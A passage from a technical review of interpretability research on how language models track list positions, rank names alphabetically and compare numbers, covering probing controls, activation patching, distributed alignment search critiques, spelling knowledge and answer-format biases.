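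The counts are only a rough guide because they include mentions of an order but not lists written in that order. Two pairs of orders are also very little evidence for a claim about frequency, and words differ from numbers in ways other than frequency. For example, a model that represents the sizes of numbers but not the ranks of words would depend more on having seen the words in order. The model could also compare words correctly but switch by mistake to the more familiar order while writing the list.

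In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used the same tests and found a much smaller gap for OpenAI's o1, an early model that works through a problem in text before it answers. It scored about the same on alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. They suspected that the lists had become too easy, so they tried lists in which every word began with "i" and the model had to compare later letters. On these, o1 was substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

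Models have improved greatly since then, and the gap may have closed on lists like these. *SortBench* tested some newer models but had no reverse-order task, and there seem to be no published reverse-order scores for 2026 models.

### Marking items by order of mention

A list position, unlike a remembered order, comes from the prompt. Much of the evidence that models track list positions comes from studies of binding, which is how a model represents what belongs with what. Suppose a prompt states that coffee is in Box Z, a stone is in Box M and a map is in Box H, then asks what Box Z contains. To answer correctly, a model has to connect Box Z with the coffee.

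Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a model adds matching marks, called binding IDs, to the two members of a pair. They found that mixtures of two working marks often work too, and that the model has trouble distinguishing marks that lie close together.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that these marks depend on an ordering identifier, which encodes where the prompt mentioned an item. They collected vectors at the box's letter in the final question and looked for the directions along which the vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, most clearly around layer 8, one direction arranged the boxes by order of mention.

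They then pushed the first box's vector along this direction in equal steps. If the direction holds the ordering identifier, each step should make the model name the next object in the prompt. In one prompt with seven boxes, this mostly happened:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected object | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

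The third step missed because each identifier covers a range of values along the direction, and a step can end in the same range as the one before or skip a range. The edits also worked on sentences with people's names, such as "the pie is sold by person John".

An ordering identifier is different from a token's position in the text. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues put filler words such as "I will find out that" before the first box, which moved every box to a later token position without changing the order of mention. The boxes' places along the direction correlated strongly with order of mention and hardly at all with the length of the filler. The boxes also kept their order along the direction when the text mentioned boxes and objects without saying which box held what, so the direction mainly encodes order rather than the relation between a box and its contents.

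### Using the mark to find an item again

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama 3 70B uses such identifiers, which Dai and colleagues didn't do. They used short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes hers contains.

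According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer through two lookups:

1. The model marks Carla as the second character and copies this mark to the word "coffee". It also marks coffee as the second drink.
2. When the question mentions Carla, another copy of her mark reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention matches the two copies and fetches the mark for "second drink".
3. Attention uses that mark to find the second drink, and fetches the word "coffee".

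To test this, they used a source prompt that reverses the order of the characters and replaces the drinks, so that Carla comes first and her drink is tea. They patched the vector from the last token of this prompt into the original story. Between layers 34 and 52, the patch made the model answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either prompt. From layer 56, it made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases. The vector therefore encodes the answer's position in the earlier layers and the word itself only in the later ones.

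A story with two characters is an easy case for this method. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used prompts with up to 20 pairs and found that models also find items in other ways. In a shorter example, the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The effect of patching the last token depends on what the vector carries:

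| What the patch carries | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

The result in the last row could occur because the patch carries the word "pie". To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source prompts whose answer, such as "cod", didn't appear in the original prompt. A patch just before the model retrieved its answer didn't make the model output "cod", but a patch one layer later did. The earlier vector must therefore hold something that helps the model find the word in the prompt, rather than the word itself.

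With 20 groups of items, position determined the answers of Gemma 2 2B only near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of them, and many other answers came from groups close to the right position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these results:

score of group i = position term + bonus if group i contains the name in the question + bonus if the pointer leads to group i

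The position term is highest at the patched position and falls off on both sides, most gradually in the middle of the list. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's output probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that picked exactly one position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating every group as equally likely. The researchers found a similar mixture in nine models from three families. Name-ordering tasks usually involve two or three names, and position marks work best in lists that short.

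The form of the marks may also depend on the length of the list. In a preliminary blog post on Qwen3-14B, *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, jackransome describes marks at the last token whose arrangement changes with the number of people in the prompt, from two to six. If this holds up, a direction learned from pairs of names may not work on a list of five. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies prompts with several facts about each entity, so the model has to track the relation as well as the entity.

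### Fetching a name and choosing one

In the binding tasks, the question includes the name of the person whose drink the model must find. "Which name comes first in the alphabet?" doesn't include a name, so the model has to work out that Brian is the answer before it can use his ordering identifier. An ordering identifier can therefore explain how a model gets from the correct list position to a name, but not how it found that position.

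An explanation based on list positions thus does not rule out one based on ranks or comparisons. Qwen could compare two numbers, determine that the first is larger, and then use an ordering identifier to retrieve it. Tracking positions alone is enough only if the answer is always in the same place, as when every list in the test is already sorted.

### Order of mention as a confound

A researcher who looks for alphabetical rank inside a model may find order of mention instead. The two are identical in a sorted list:

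| List in the prompt | Order of mention | Alphabetical rank | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Brian, Clara, Diana | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Clara, Anna, Diana, Brian | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0 |
| Diana, Clara, Brian, Anna | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | -1 |

If a probe trained on sorted lists puts every name in the right place, it could be reading either rank or order of mention. On the second list, a probe for rank should still put Anna first, while a probe for order of mention should put Clara first.

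Shuffling the names in the prompt doesn't always separate order of mention from rank, because a model that writes out a sorted list mentions the names in rank order. Taking vectors from the names in the shuffled prompt, rather than from those in the answer, avoids this problem.

An edit can also separate the two variables. If a direction represents order of mention, pushing Clara's vector towards the start should affect the answer to "Who did the text mention first?" but not to "Who comes first in the alphabet?" If it represents alphabetical rank, the edit should affect only the second answer.

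The best evidence on number comparisons largely avoids this confound, because Hindupur and colleagues included every pair of numbers in both orders.

### Controls for name tasks

Each control works against only some of the shortcuts. The table gives the expected accuracy of each method when a model must pick the name that comes first alphabetically, or last where noted.

| Test | Remembered order of these names | Order of mention | Alphabetical ranks |
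|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names, sorted list | High | High | High |
| Familiar names, shuffled list | High | Chance | High |
| Invented names, sorted list | Chance | High | High |
| Invented names, shuffled list | Chance | Chance | High |
| Familiar names, sorted list, asking for the last | High, or lower if reverse order is rare | High | High |

Only the shuffled list of invented names rules out both shortcuts. Reversing the question is more useful with shuffled lists, because it changes the answer while the names and their order of mention stay the same. It doesn't help with a sorted list, where the model can pick the last name mentioned. Reversing the question also tests the frequency argument more cleanly than sorting does. The model gives only one name, so it can't slip into a familiar order while writing a list, and a gap between "first" and "last" would have to come from an earlier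 step.

Invented names such as "Brelda" and "Clovin" usually split into several tokens, so a model may handle them differently from "Brian" and "Clara", which are often single tokens. A low score on invented names could mean that the model depends on remembered orders, or that it has trouble with the spelling. Real names that rarely appear together in lists would be a useful middle case.

### Why new items need more than recall

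Models can sort items whose order they can't have memorised. One of the harder tasks in SortBench uses random strings of five lowercase letters. There are about 12 million (26⁵) such strings, which form about 70 trillion pairs. Another task adds the same three letters to the start of every word in a list, as in "rrrHello", so that models can't sort the items by their first three letters.

SortBench bases its sorting score on how many pairs of items, and how many neighbours, are in the right order. A random arrangement would score about 0.5. Across nine harder tasks with strings and numbers, o3-mini averaged 0.982, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.925 and GPT-4o 0.885. With long lists of random strings, o3-mini mainly erred by dropping or adding items, which this score does not measure.

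Recall of particular lists can't explain these results, so the models must use something more general, such as the order of the letters. That order comes from memory too, but a person who sorts names also relies on a memorised alphabet. A newly defined alphabet, like the one in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, would test whether a model can sort by an order it has only just read.

Familiar orders can still interfere with the requested one. When the task in SortBench was to sort number words such as "one" and "three-thousand" alphabetically, o3-mini often converted them to numbers and sorted them by size. The models without a reasoning stage didn't make this mistake.

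The high scores are also weak evidence about where the comparison takes place. Since o3-mini can write out intermediate steps, it may compare two strings letter by letter in text rather than within a single pass through the network. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without such steps, so they must do more of the computation internally, but they could be either comparing ranks or selecting the next item through attention.

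## Whether an order found inside the model is the one it uses

Under all three views, researchers could read an order from a model's activations, but the views differ on whether the rest of the network uses it. If the model ranks the names and compares the ranks, changing Clara's rank should change the answer. If attention selects the name, the rank affects the answer only through the scores an attention head gives the names. If the model follows a remembered order or a list position, a probe might find a rank at "Clara" that has no effect on the answer.

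### Readable comparisons behind wrong answers

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), Yuchi, Du and Eisner asked seven open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered perfectly when both numbers were in the same notation, but got only 50% to 70% right when the notations differed, compared with 50% for guessing.

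Yuchi and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict which number was larger from the vector at the last token of the question. The classifier was right far more often than the models' own answers were. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on questions of this kind in two ways. All figures are percentages of 1,600 questions that neither the classifier nor the models had trained on.

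| Model | Probe | Model's answers | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
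| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral and Llama 2 nearly always gave the second number, whatever its value. The prompt included one worked example, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in it, Llama 2 switched to always giving the first number. It was copying the position of the example's answer. The two models' answers didn't depend on any order the probe could read.

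The probe results and the models' answers aren't fully comparable, because the probes used prompts without a worked example. The order might be harder to read in a prompt that leads the model to copy. The gap may also occur mostly in small models. GPT-4.1, a larger closed model, answered 94% of the questions correctly, but outside researchers can't probe it.

Across the seven models, higher probe accuracy at the best layer didn't correspond to more accurate answers, since Llama 2 had the second-best probe and nearly the worst answers. Probes on the first three layers were much weaker, but Yuchi and colleagues found that their average accuracy correlated strongly with answer accuracy. They suggest that a comparison readable only in late layers comes too late to help with the answer. That is plausible, but with seven models the correlation could also mean that some models are better with numbers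 throughout.

The fine-tuning experiment was meant to test whether the link is causal. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to write the right answer. The second version added a term for the probe:

training loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

The probe term favours changes that make the comparison easier to read from a layer about nine-tenths of the way through the network. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 94.8% with the probe term. The probe term improved accuracy for six of the seven models and lowered it slightly for Llama 3.1. A similar term for the sizes of the individual numbers didn't help, perhaps because those sizes were already very easy to read.

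Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge leads to better answers. The gain is consistent with that conclusion, but the probe term also changes the layers before the probe, so it may have improved how the model processes the two notations without the model ever using the direction the probe reads. They acknowledge that they didn't change the representation during a run to see whether the answer changed. Their results therefore show that a model can fail to use an order that a probe can read, but not whether the models use that order when they answer correctly.

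### When the probe does the comparing

A probe can also find a comparison that the model never made. Suppose the vector at the end of "Clara or Brian?" contains both ranks, along separate directions, from 1 for A to 26 for Z. A linear probe can subtract one from the other:

probe score = rank of first name - rank of second name

The score for Clara and Brian is 3 - 2 = 1, and for Anna and Brian it is 1 - 2 = -1. A positive score means the second name comes first in the alphabet. The probe would be right for every pair with different initials, even if no part of the model subtracted the ranks.

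The classifier in the mixed-notation study might have done the same. Yuchi and colleagues tested this by predicting each number's size separately and comparing the two predictions. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, this method did no better than chance, while the classifier did much better in four of the seven models. In those four, the classifier also did better than a regression that predicted the ratio of the numbers from the same final vector. Yuchi and colleagues infer that these models make the comparison themselves. However, they trained the classifier only to get the order right, whereas they trained the regressions to predict values across a range from two-digit to nine-digit numbers. The classifier might therefore do better on close pairs even if it only subtracts one size from the other.

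The more powerful a probe is, the less its accuracy shows about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before the current generation, and trained probes to label each word with its part of speech. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. The model's vectors can't contain these random labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

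selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its high control score shows that it can learn almost any labels it is given. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

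For names, a control task could assign each name a random place in an invented order and train the probe to compare names by that order. If the probe did as well as on the real alphabet, it would be memorising names. But a probe that subtracts two real ranks would pass this test by doing worse on the invented order, because the vector contains the real ranks and not the invented ones. A control task can help show that the ranks come from the model, but not that the model, rather than the probe, compares them.

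*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to the control tasks. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The control task therefore rewards pure memorising, unlike the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using a probe, which reflects both the probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to learn the labels.

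Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a patch from a given point in a chain of reasoning steps would succeed. Patches from early points succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. A similar control would suit lists of names, where a probe for alphabetical rank may instead detect the order in which the names were mentioned.

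### Patches that activate an idle pathway

Patching avoids the problem of a probe powerful enough to compute the order itself, because the model has to produce the new answer. But distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction that best produces the expected answers when patched, and the model may not normally use that direction.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number from input to output. It has three neurons:

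- The first holds the input, but the output ignores it.
- The second is always 0, but the output would count it twice.
- The third holds the input, and the output counts it once.

output = 2 × second neuron + third neuron

With an input of 1, the neurons hold (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they hold (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Patching the third neuron's value from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should.

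An experimenter could instead patch along the direction halfway between the first and second neurons. The two runs differ along this direction because of the first neuron, and the patch spreads that difference over both neurons. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although neither neuron contributes anything in a normal run. The first is disconnected (it varies with the input but can't affect the output), and the second is dormant (it could affect the output but doesn't vary).

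Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched separately in the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. They then measured what percentage of the correct name's logit lead each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average after the patch.

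| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | -8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches work. No part of the residual stream is cut off from every later component, so for that column Makelov and colleagues counted whatever the main name-copying heads don't read as disconnected. The residual stream is a safer place to look because everything that later layers receive at a token position passes through it, whereas the real signal can bypass an MLP layer.

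Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activity in real networks naturally varies along directions that later parts of the network don't use, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, they apply the test to the third neuron, which carries the signal. After they remove its disconnected part, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

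This example depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues patch along it without restoring its length to one. They expect restoring it to make the problem worse, but it does the opposite. With the length restored, the neurons become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The general point about natural variation still holds, so a disconnected part alone isn't a reason to dismiss a direction. A large loss of effect when that part is removed is more worrying, especially if patching the whole vector also fails.

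Their second reply is that the effect is too small to count as a finding. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own study of price comparisons in Alpaca. They also note that a patch can remove half of a very small lead without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component responsible for half of the lead matters even if it can't change the answer alone, because several components often share a signal.

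Both groups reach much the same practical conclusion on this task. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction after layer 8 had an IIA of about 70%, and the one in the MLP had an IIA of about 4%. They also traced where the information enters the residual stream. IIA was about 11% before layer 8 and 69% after it, and most of the increase came from the attention heads.

A direction learned from too few examples can also be a shortcut. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer from the source prompt, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones. The experiment with names did test on new names and sentence patterns, but Makelov and colleagues still found that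 DAS overfits when its training examples contain only a few names, which is a risk for any study of name sorting.

In Qwen, patching the size direction at the first number worked far better than patching the whole vector, which is a similar warning sign. This kind of error is less likely in the residual stream, where the direction lies, but the result at that site is weak evidence by itself. The plane that holds both numbers' sizes doesn't have this problem.

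### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network matches any algorithm perfectly if an arbitrarily complicated reversible function replaces the rotation that DAS learns. They make fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs give different activations and that the activations can lead to every possible output.

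The reason is similar to the problem with powerful probes. If every prompt has its own vector, a sufficiently flexible function can do the comparing itself by identifying the prompt, computing the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supplying a vector that makes the network give that answer.

In practice, Sutter and colleagues used flexible functions to reach an IIA of 100% on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. As training went on, simpler functions were enough for a perfect score. Training therefore seems to change something the method can detect, but they found no principled way to decide how simple a function has to be before its success counts as evidence.

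The usual defence is to allow only linear functions, to which the proof doesn't apply. Muratore and Mathis do this and give the proof as their reason. Sutter and colleagues reply that the restriction assumes models store information linearly, which may not always be true. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the assumption some support, reporting that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks do. In Qwen, numbers lie on a curve, but intervening along a straight direction was enough to change the comparison.

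*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear functions can also combine unrelated features into something that behaves like the hypothesised variable. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less flexible, but they failed to find meaningful representations in harder tasks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this may not show where the network represents each variable.

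For a name-sorting study, the simplest safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search also reaches a high IIA on that copy, it is too flexible to be informative.

### Sufficiency, necessity and backup components

A patch that changes the answer in the right way shows that changing the activation is sufficient to change the answer, but not that the activation is necessary for the task. To test whether Clara's rank is necessary, researchers would remove it, for example by replacing it with the average over many names, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

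An order found inside the model can be sufficient to change its answer without being necessary for it. For example, a model might compare the names' first letters by two separate routes, and a strong enough edit to either one might change the answer. Neither route would be necessary, because if one were removed, the model could still compare the letters by the other.

Backup components make necessity harder to detect because they become active only when another component fails. Suppose one attention head adds 2 logits to Brian's lead over Clara and other parts add 0.5. A backup head adds nothing in a normal run but 1.5 logits when the first head is disabled, so the lead falls only from 2.5 to 2.

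| Disabled | Brian's lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Main head | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |
| Main head and backup head | 0.5 |

Disabling the main head alone reduces the lead by only 0.5, which makes the head look unimportant even though it normally supplies most of the lead. Similarly, when researchers disabled GPT-2's name-mover heads, other heads copied the name instead. Researchers call this self-repair the hydra effect.

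If removing an order from the model's vectors doesn't change performance, the result is difficult to interpret. When Hanna and colleagues removed the directions that ordered the start years in GPT-2, performance barely changed. The model might not have used those directions, or it might have had the same information elsewhere. A drop in performance can also mislead, because the removal may push the vector into a state that never occurs normally and disrupt the model's processing in general. Removing an equally large but unrelated part of the vector helps estimate how much of the drop comes from this general disruption.

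A signal may also be spread over many components, none of them sufficient alone. Wu and colleagues searched each attention head in GPT-2's layer 8 separately for the name's position, and every head had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0%. IIA dropped most when either of two heads was left out, but those two together scored below 20%. Only a much larger group of heads carried the signal well.

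Hindupur and colleagues' freezing experiment shows that much of the patch's effect passes through the 12 neurons, but it too leaves open whether Qwen could compare two numbers without them.

### Checks for a convincing case

No single test answers all of these objections. For a claim that a model ranks names and uses the ranks to answer, the most useful checks are:

- The probe should work on names it hasn't seen and do much worse on an invented order.
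- Edits should produce the specific answer that the hypothesis predicts. Moving Clara's rank before Brian's should make the model answer "Clara", and moving it further back should leave "Brian" in place.
- The patch should work on new names and new wordings, and clearly better than random directions or the same search on an untrained model.
- The effect should remain after researchers remove the disconnected part of the direction. If patching the whole vector fails, they need to explain why.
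- Researchers should identify the components that write the rank and those that read it. Holding the readers at their unpatched values should block the patch.
- Removing the rank from every place that holds it, including backup components, should damage name sorting more than removing unrelated information does. It should do little harm to tasks that don't need alphabetical order.

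## What a model's answer does and does not show

Researchers who edit a model's internals judge each edit by whether the model's answer changes. But the answer depends on more than the comparison. To reply "Brian", a model also has to know how both names are spelled and follow the answer format, and an error in either can look like a failed comparison.

### How much of a name's spelling a model knows

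In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested how well four models with about 7 billion parameters know the letters inside their tokens. They showed each model three words written out letter by letter, then asked it to spell a new one-token word or word fragment of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of the tokens perfectly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 59% perfectly. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell for later letters but was still above 70% for the fifth.

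In every model but Amber, probes trained on each token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy and did worse on later letters. The later letters could be reliably identified only from deeper layers, while the model was spelling the token out. The embedding probes had three layers because a linear probe couldn't identify letters from the embeddings, so they may have computed some of the letter information themselves.

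A model needs only the first letters to put Clara and Brian in alphabetical order. For Clara and Clare it needs the fifth letters, and if it answers immediately, it has to find them without writing out the first four. That may be harder than spelling the whole name. Hiraoka and Inui cite earlier studies in which models could spell a word but often couldn't name the letter at a given position.

Suppose a model compares letters perfectly but knows the fifth letter of a name only 70% of the time, and guesses if it is missing either letter. It knows both letters in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and guesses correctly in half of the rest:

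expected accuracy = 0.49 + 0.51 / 2 = 0.745

A score of about 75% on pairs like Clara and Clare is therefore compatible with a flawless comparison.

A model can also store a word's first letter where a search for a general first-letter feature would miss it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of single tokens. Linear probes could read the letter from the residual stream at the token. The researchers then looked for it in the features of sparse autoencoders. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. A feature specific to "short" supplied the letter instead. Switching that feature off affected the answer much less after the researchers removed the part of it that pointed along the probe's "S" direction.

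Similarly, a feature for "starts with C" might stay inactive on "Clara" because a feature for that name already encodes its first letter. A researcher who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent Clara's initial.

### Correct letter counts and wrong answers

A model can also have the right information about letters and still give a wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3, each for a third of the questions, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while the Llama base models gave the three answers about equally often.

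Linear probes nevertheless read the correct count from the last token of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words they hadn't been trained on. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems not to reach that point.

The researchers then used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the correct one. The last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B widened this gap by about 21 percentage points, and the final MLP of Llama 3.2 3B alone widened it by about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that the models compute the count but that late components suppress it in favour of a default answer.

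The logit-lens evidence for suppression is weaker than it appears, because the analysis included only questions that the models got wrong. On those questions, the wrong answer must end up more probable than the correct one. If neither answer has much probability in the early layers, the gap between them will grow late in the network even if the correct count was never the more probable answer. Patching provides some separate support for suppression. When the researchers took the output of one final-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B from a prompt with the correct answer and patched it in, that answer became less likely.

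A model might work out that Brian comes before Clara but still write whichever name is listed first. In a similar case, probes on mixed-notation numbers outperformed the models' answers.

### Why names are harder to interpret than two-digit numbers

Qwen reads each digit of a two-digit number as a separate token, so it doesn't have to remember how the number is written. There are also only 90 such numbers, which makes it practical to test every pair. Pairs of names vary much more in what they demand:

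| Pair | What decides the order | Possible cause of an error besides the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clara, Brian | First letter | A preference for one of the names |
| Clara, Clare | Fifth letter | Poor knowledge of later letters |
| Ann, Anna | Length | Not knowing that the shorter name comes first |
| Brelda, Clovin | First letter | Letters spread over several tokens |

Splitting a name into several tokens also makes patching harder. The first token may be enough to identify the initial, but only the last can hold information about the whole name. If Brelda has three tokens and Brian has one, it isn't obvious which vector should replace which. Hiraoka and Inui avoided this problem by testing only single tokens, but they also used only lowercase letters, so their results don't directly cover names like "Clara".

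The same word can have several token sequences, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a model has to learn the spelling behind each one. In the paper's experiments, adding information about a token's letters to its embedding improved models with 40 million to 800 million parameters on spelling tasks and general benchmarks. The method could help diagnose errors in name sorting. If a model sorted names much better with these embeddings, poor spelling knowledge would probably explain many of the original errors.

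A name's frequency complicates the results in two ways. A model has probably seen more text that shows how a common name is spelled, which should make its answers more accurate. It may also be more likely to write a common name whether or not it is correct. To separate these effects, researchers can pair names of similar frequency and make each name the right answer in half of its pairs. They can also ask the model to spell each name first and drop the ones it gets wrong, as El-Shangiti and colleagues did with birth years.

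### Replying with a name, a letter or yes and no

The answer format adds a step after the comparison, and each format has its own likely biases:

| Question | Added step | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Which name comes first, Clara or Brian? | Copy the chosen name | Towards a list position or a familiar name |
| Which name comes first? A. Clara B. Brian | Find the letter of the chosen name | Towards a letter or a list position |
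| Does Clara come before Brian? | Turn the order into a verdict | Towards "yes" or "no" |

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how models find the letter that matches their answer. In the simplest task, the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks for its colour, and lists four colours labelled A to D. All the models could write the colour when the prompt had no options, but some failed when they had to reply with a letter, so those failures must come from the multiple-choice format.

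To find which layers determine the letter a model answers with, researchers copied the vector at the last token from one prompt into another that listed the correct option in a different place. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, layer 24 determined the letter, mainly through a single attention head. Later layers raised that letter's score. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters about equally, so the choice between letters came from attention.

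Unusual labels delayed this process. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D. Olmo switched to the correct labels only at layer 29, and Qwen at layer 23. A patch that changed the labels but not the position of the right option also took effect at layer 29 in Olmo. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 its label. This agrees with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where models seem to find a position before they retrieve a letter.

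*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also reports two stages. The line break after an option often contains easily readable information about whether that option is correct, and the model later matches the winning option to its letter, near the end of the prompt. In a name-sorting study, patching the final letter could therefore locate the second stage and miss a comparison made much earlier.

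The choice of labels can also change the score greatly. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) changed only the labels in multiple-choice tests. On one set of reading questions, Mistral 7B scored 80.4% with the labels A to D and 54.5% with i to iv. The researchers used path patching on Llama 2 7B to find attention heads that respond to such a change. Nearly all the most important heads were in layers 15 to 25, and the two with the largest effects attended mainly to the labels rather than the text of the options.

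Accuracy rose slightly when Yang and colleagues disabled the most important heads, and they take this as evidence that these heads cause the bias. That is plausible, but a search that changes only the labels will find heads that process labels, whether or not those heads cause mistakes. Other heads may also have compensated for the disabled ones.

A yes/no question avoids labels but introduces other biases. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts in five wordings. The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". A plain yes/no wording asked whether the first option was right, and the other three asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with it. In English, the models answered "no" to the plain yes/no wording 31% to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral wording. Braun concludes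 that the models favour "no", partly because "no" also seemed too common when they were asked whether they disagreed.

Part of the effect could instead come from a preference for the first option in the neutral wording, where the order never changed. With two options, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first 2,915 times out of 3,394. To be consistent, it should have answered "no" 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed with that option, but it did so only 1,390 times. In English, all five models chose the first option less often under both the plain yes/no wording and the "disagree" wording than under the neutral wording.

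### Whether a "right or wrong" direction encodes order

The direction that Lu and colleagues found for support of opinions also separates true from false statements such as "a comes before b". It could encode the order of the letters or only the model's general tendency to agree.

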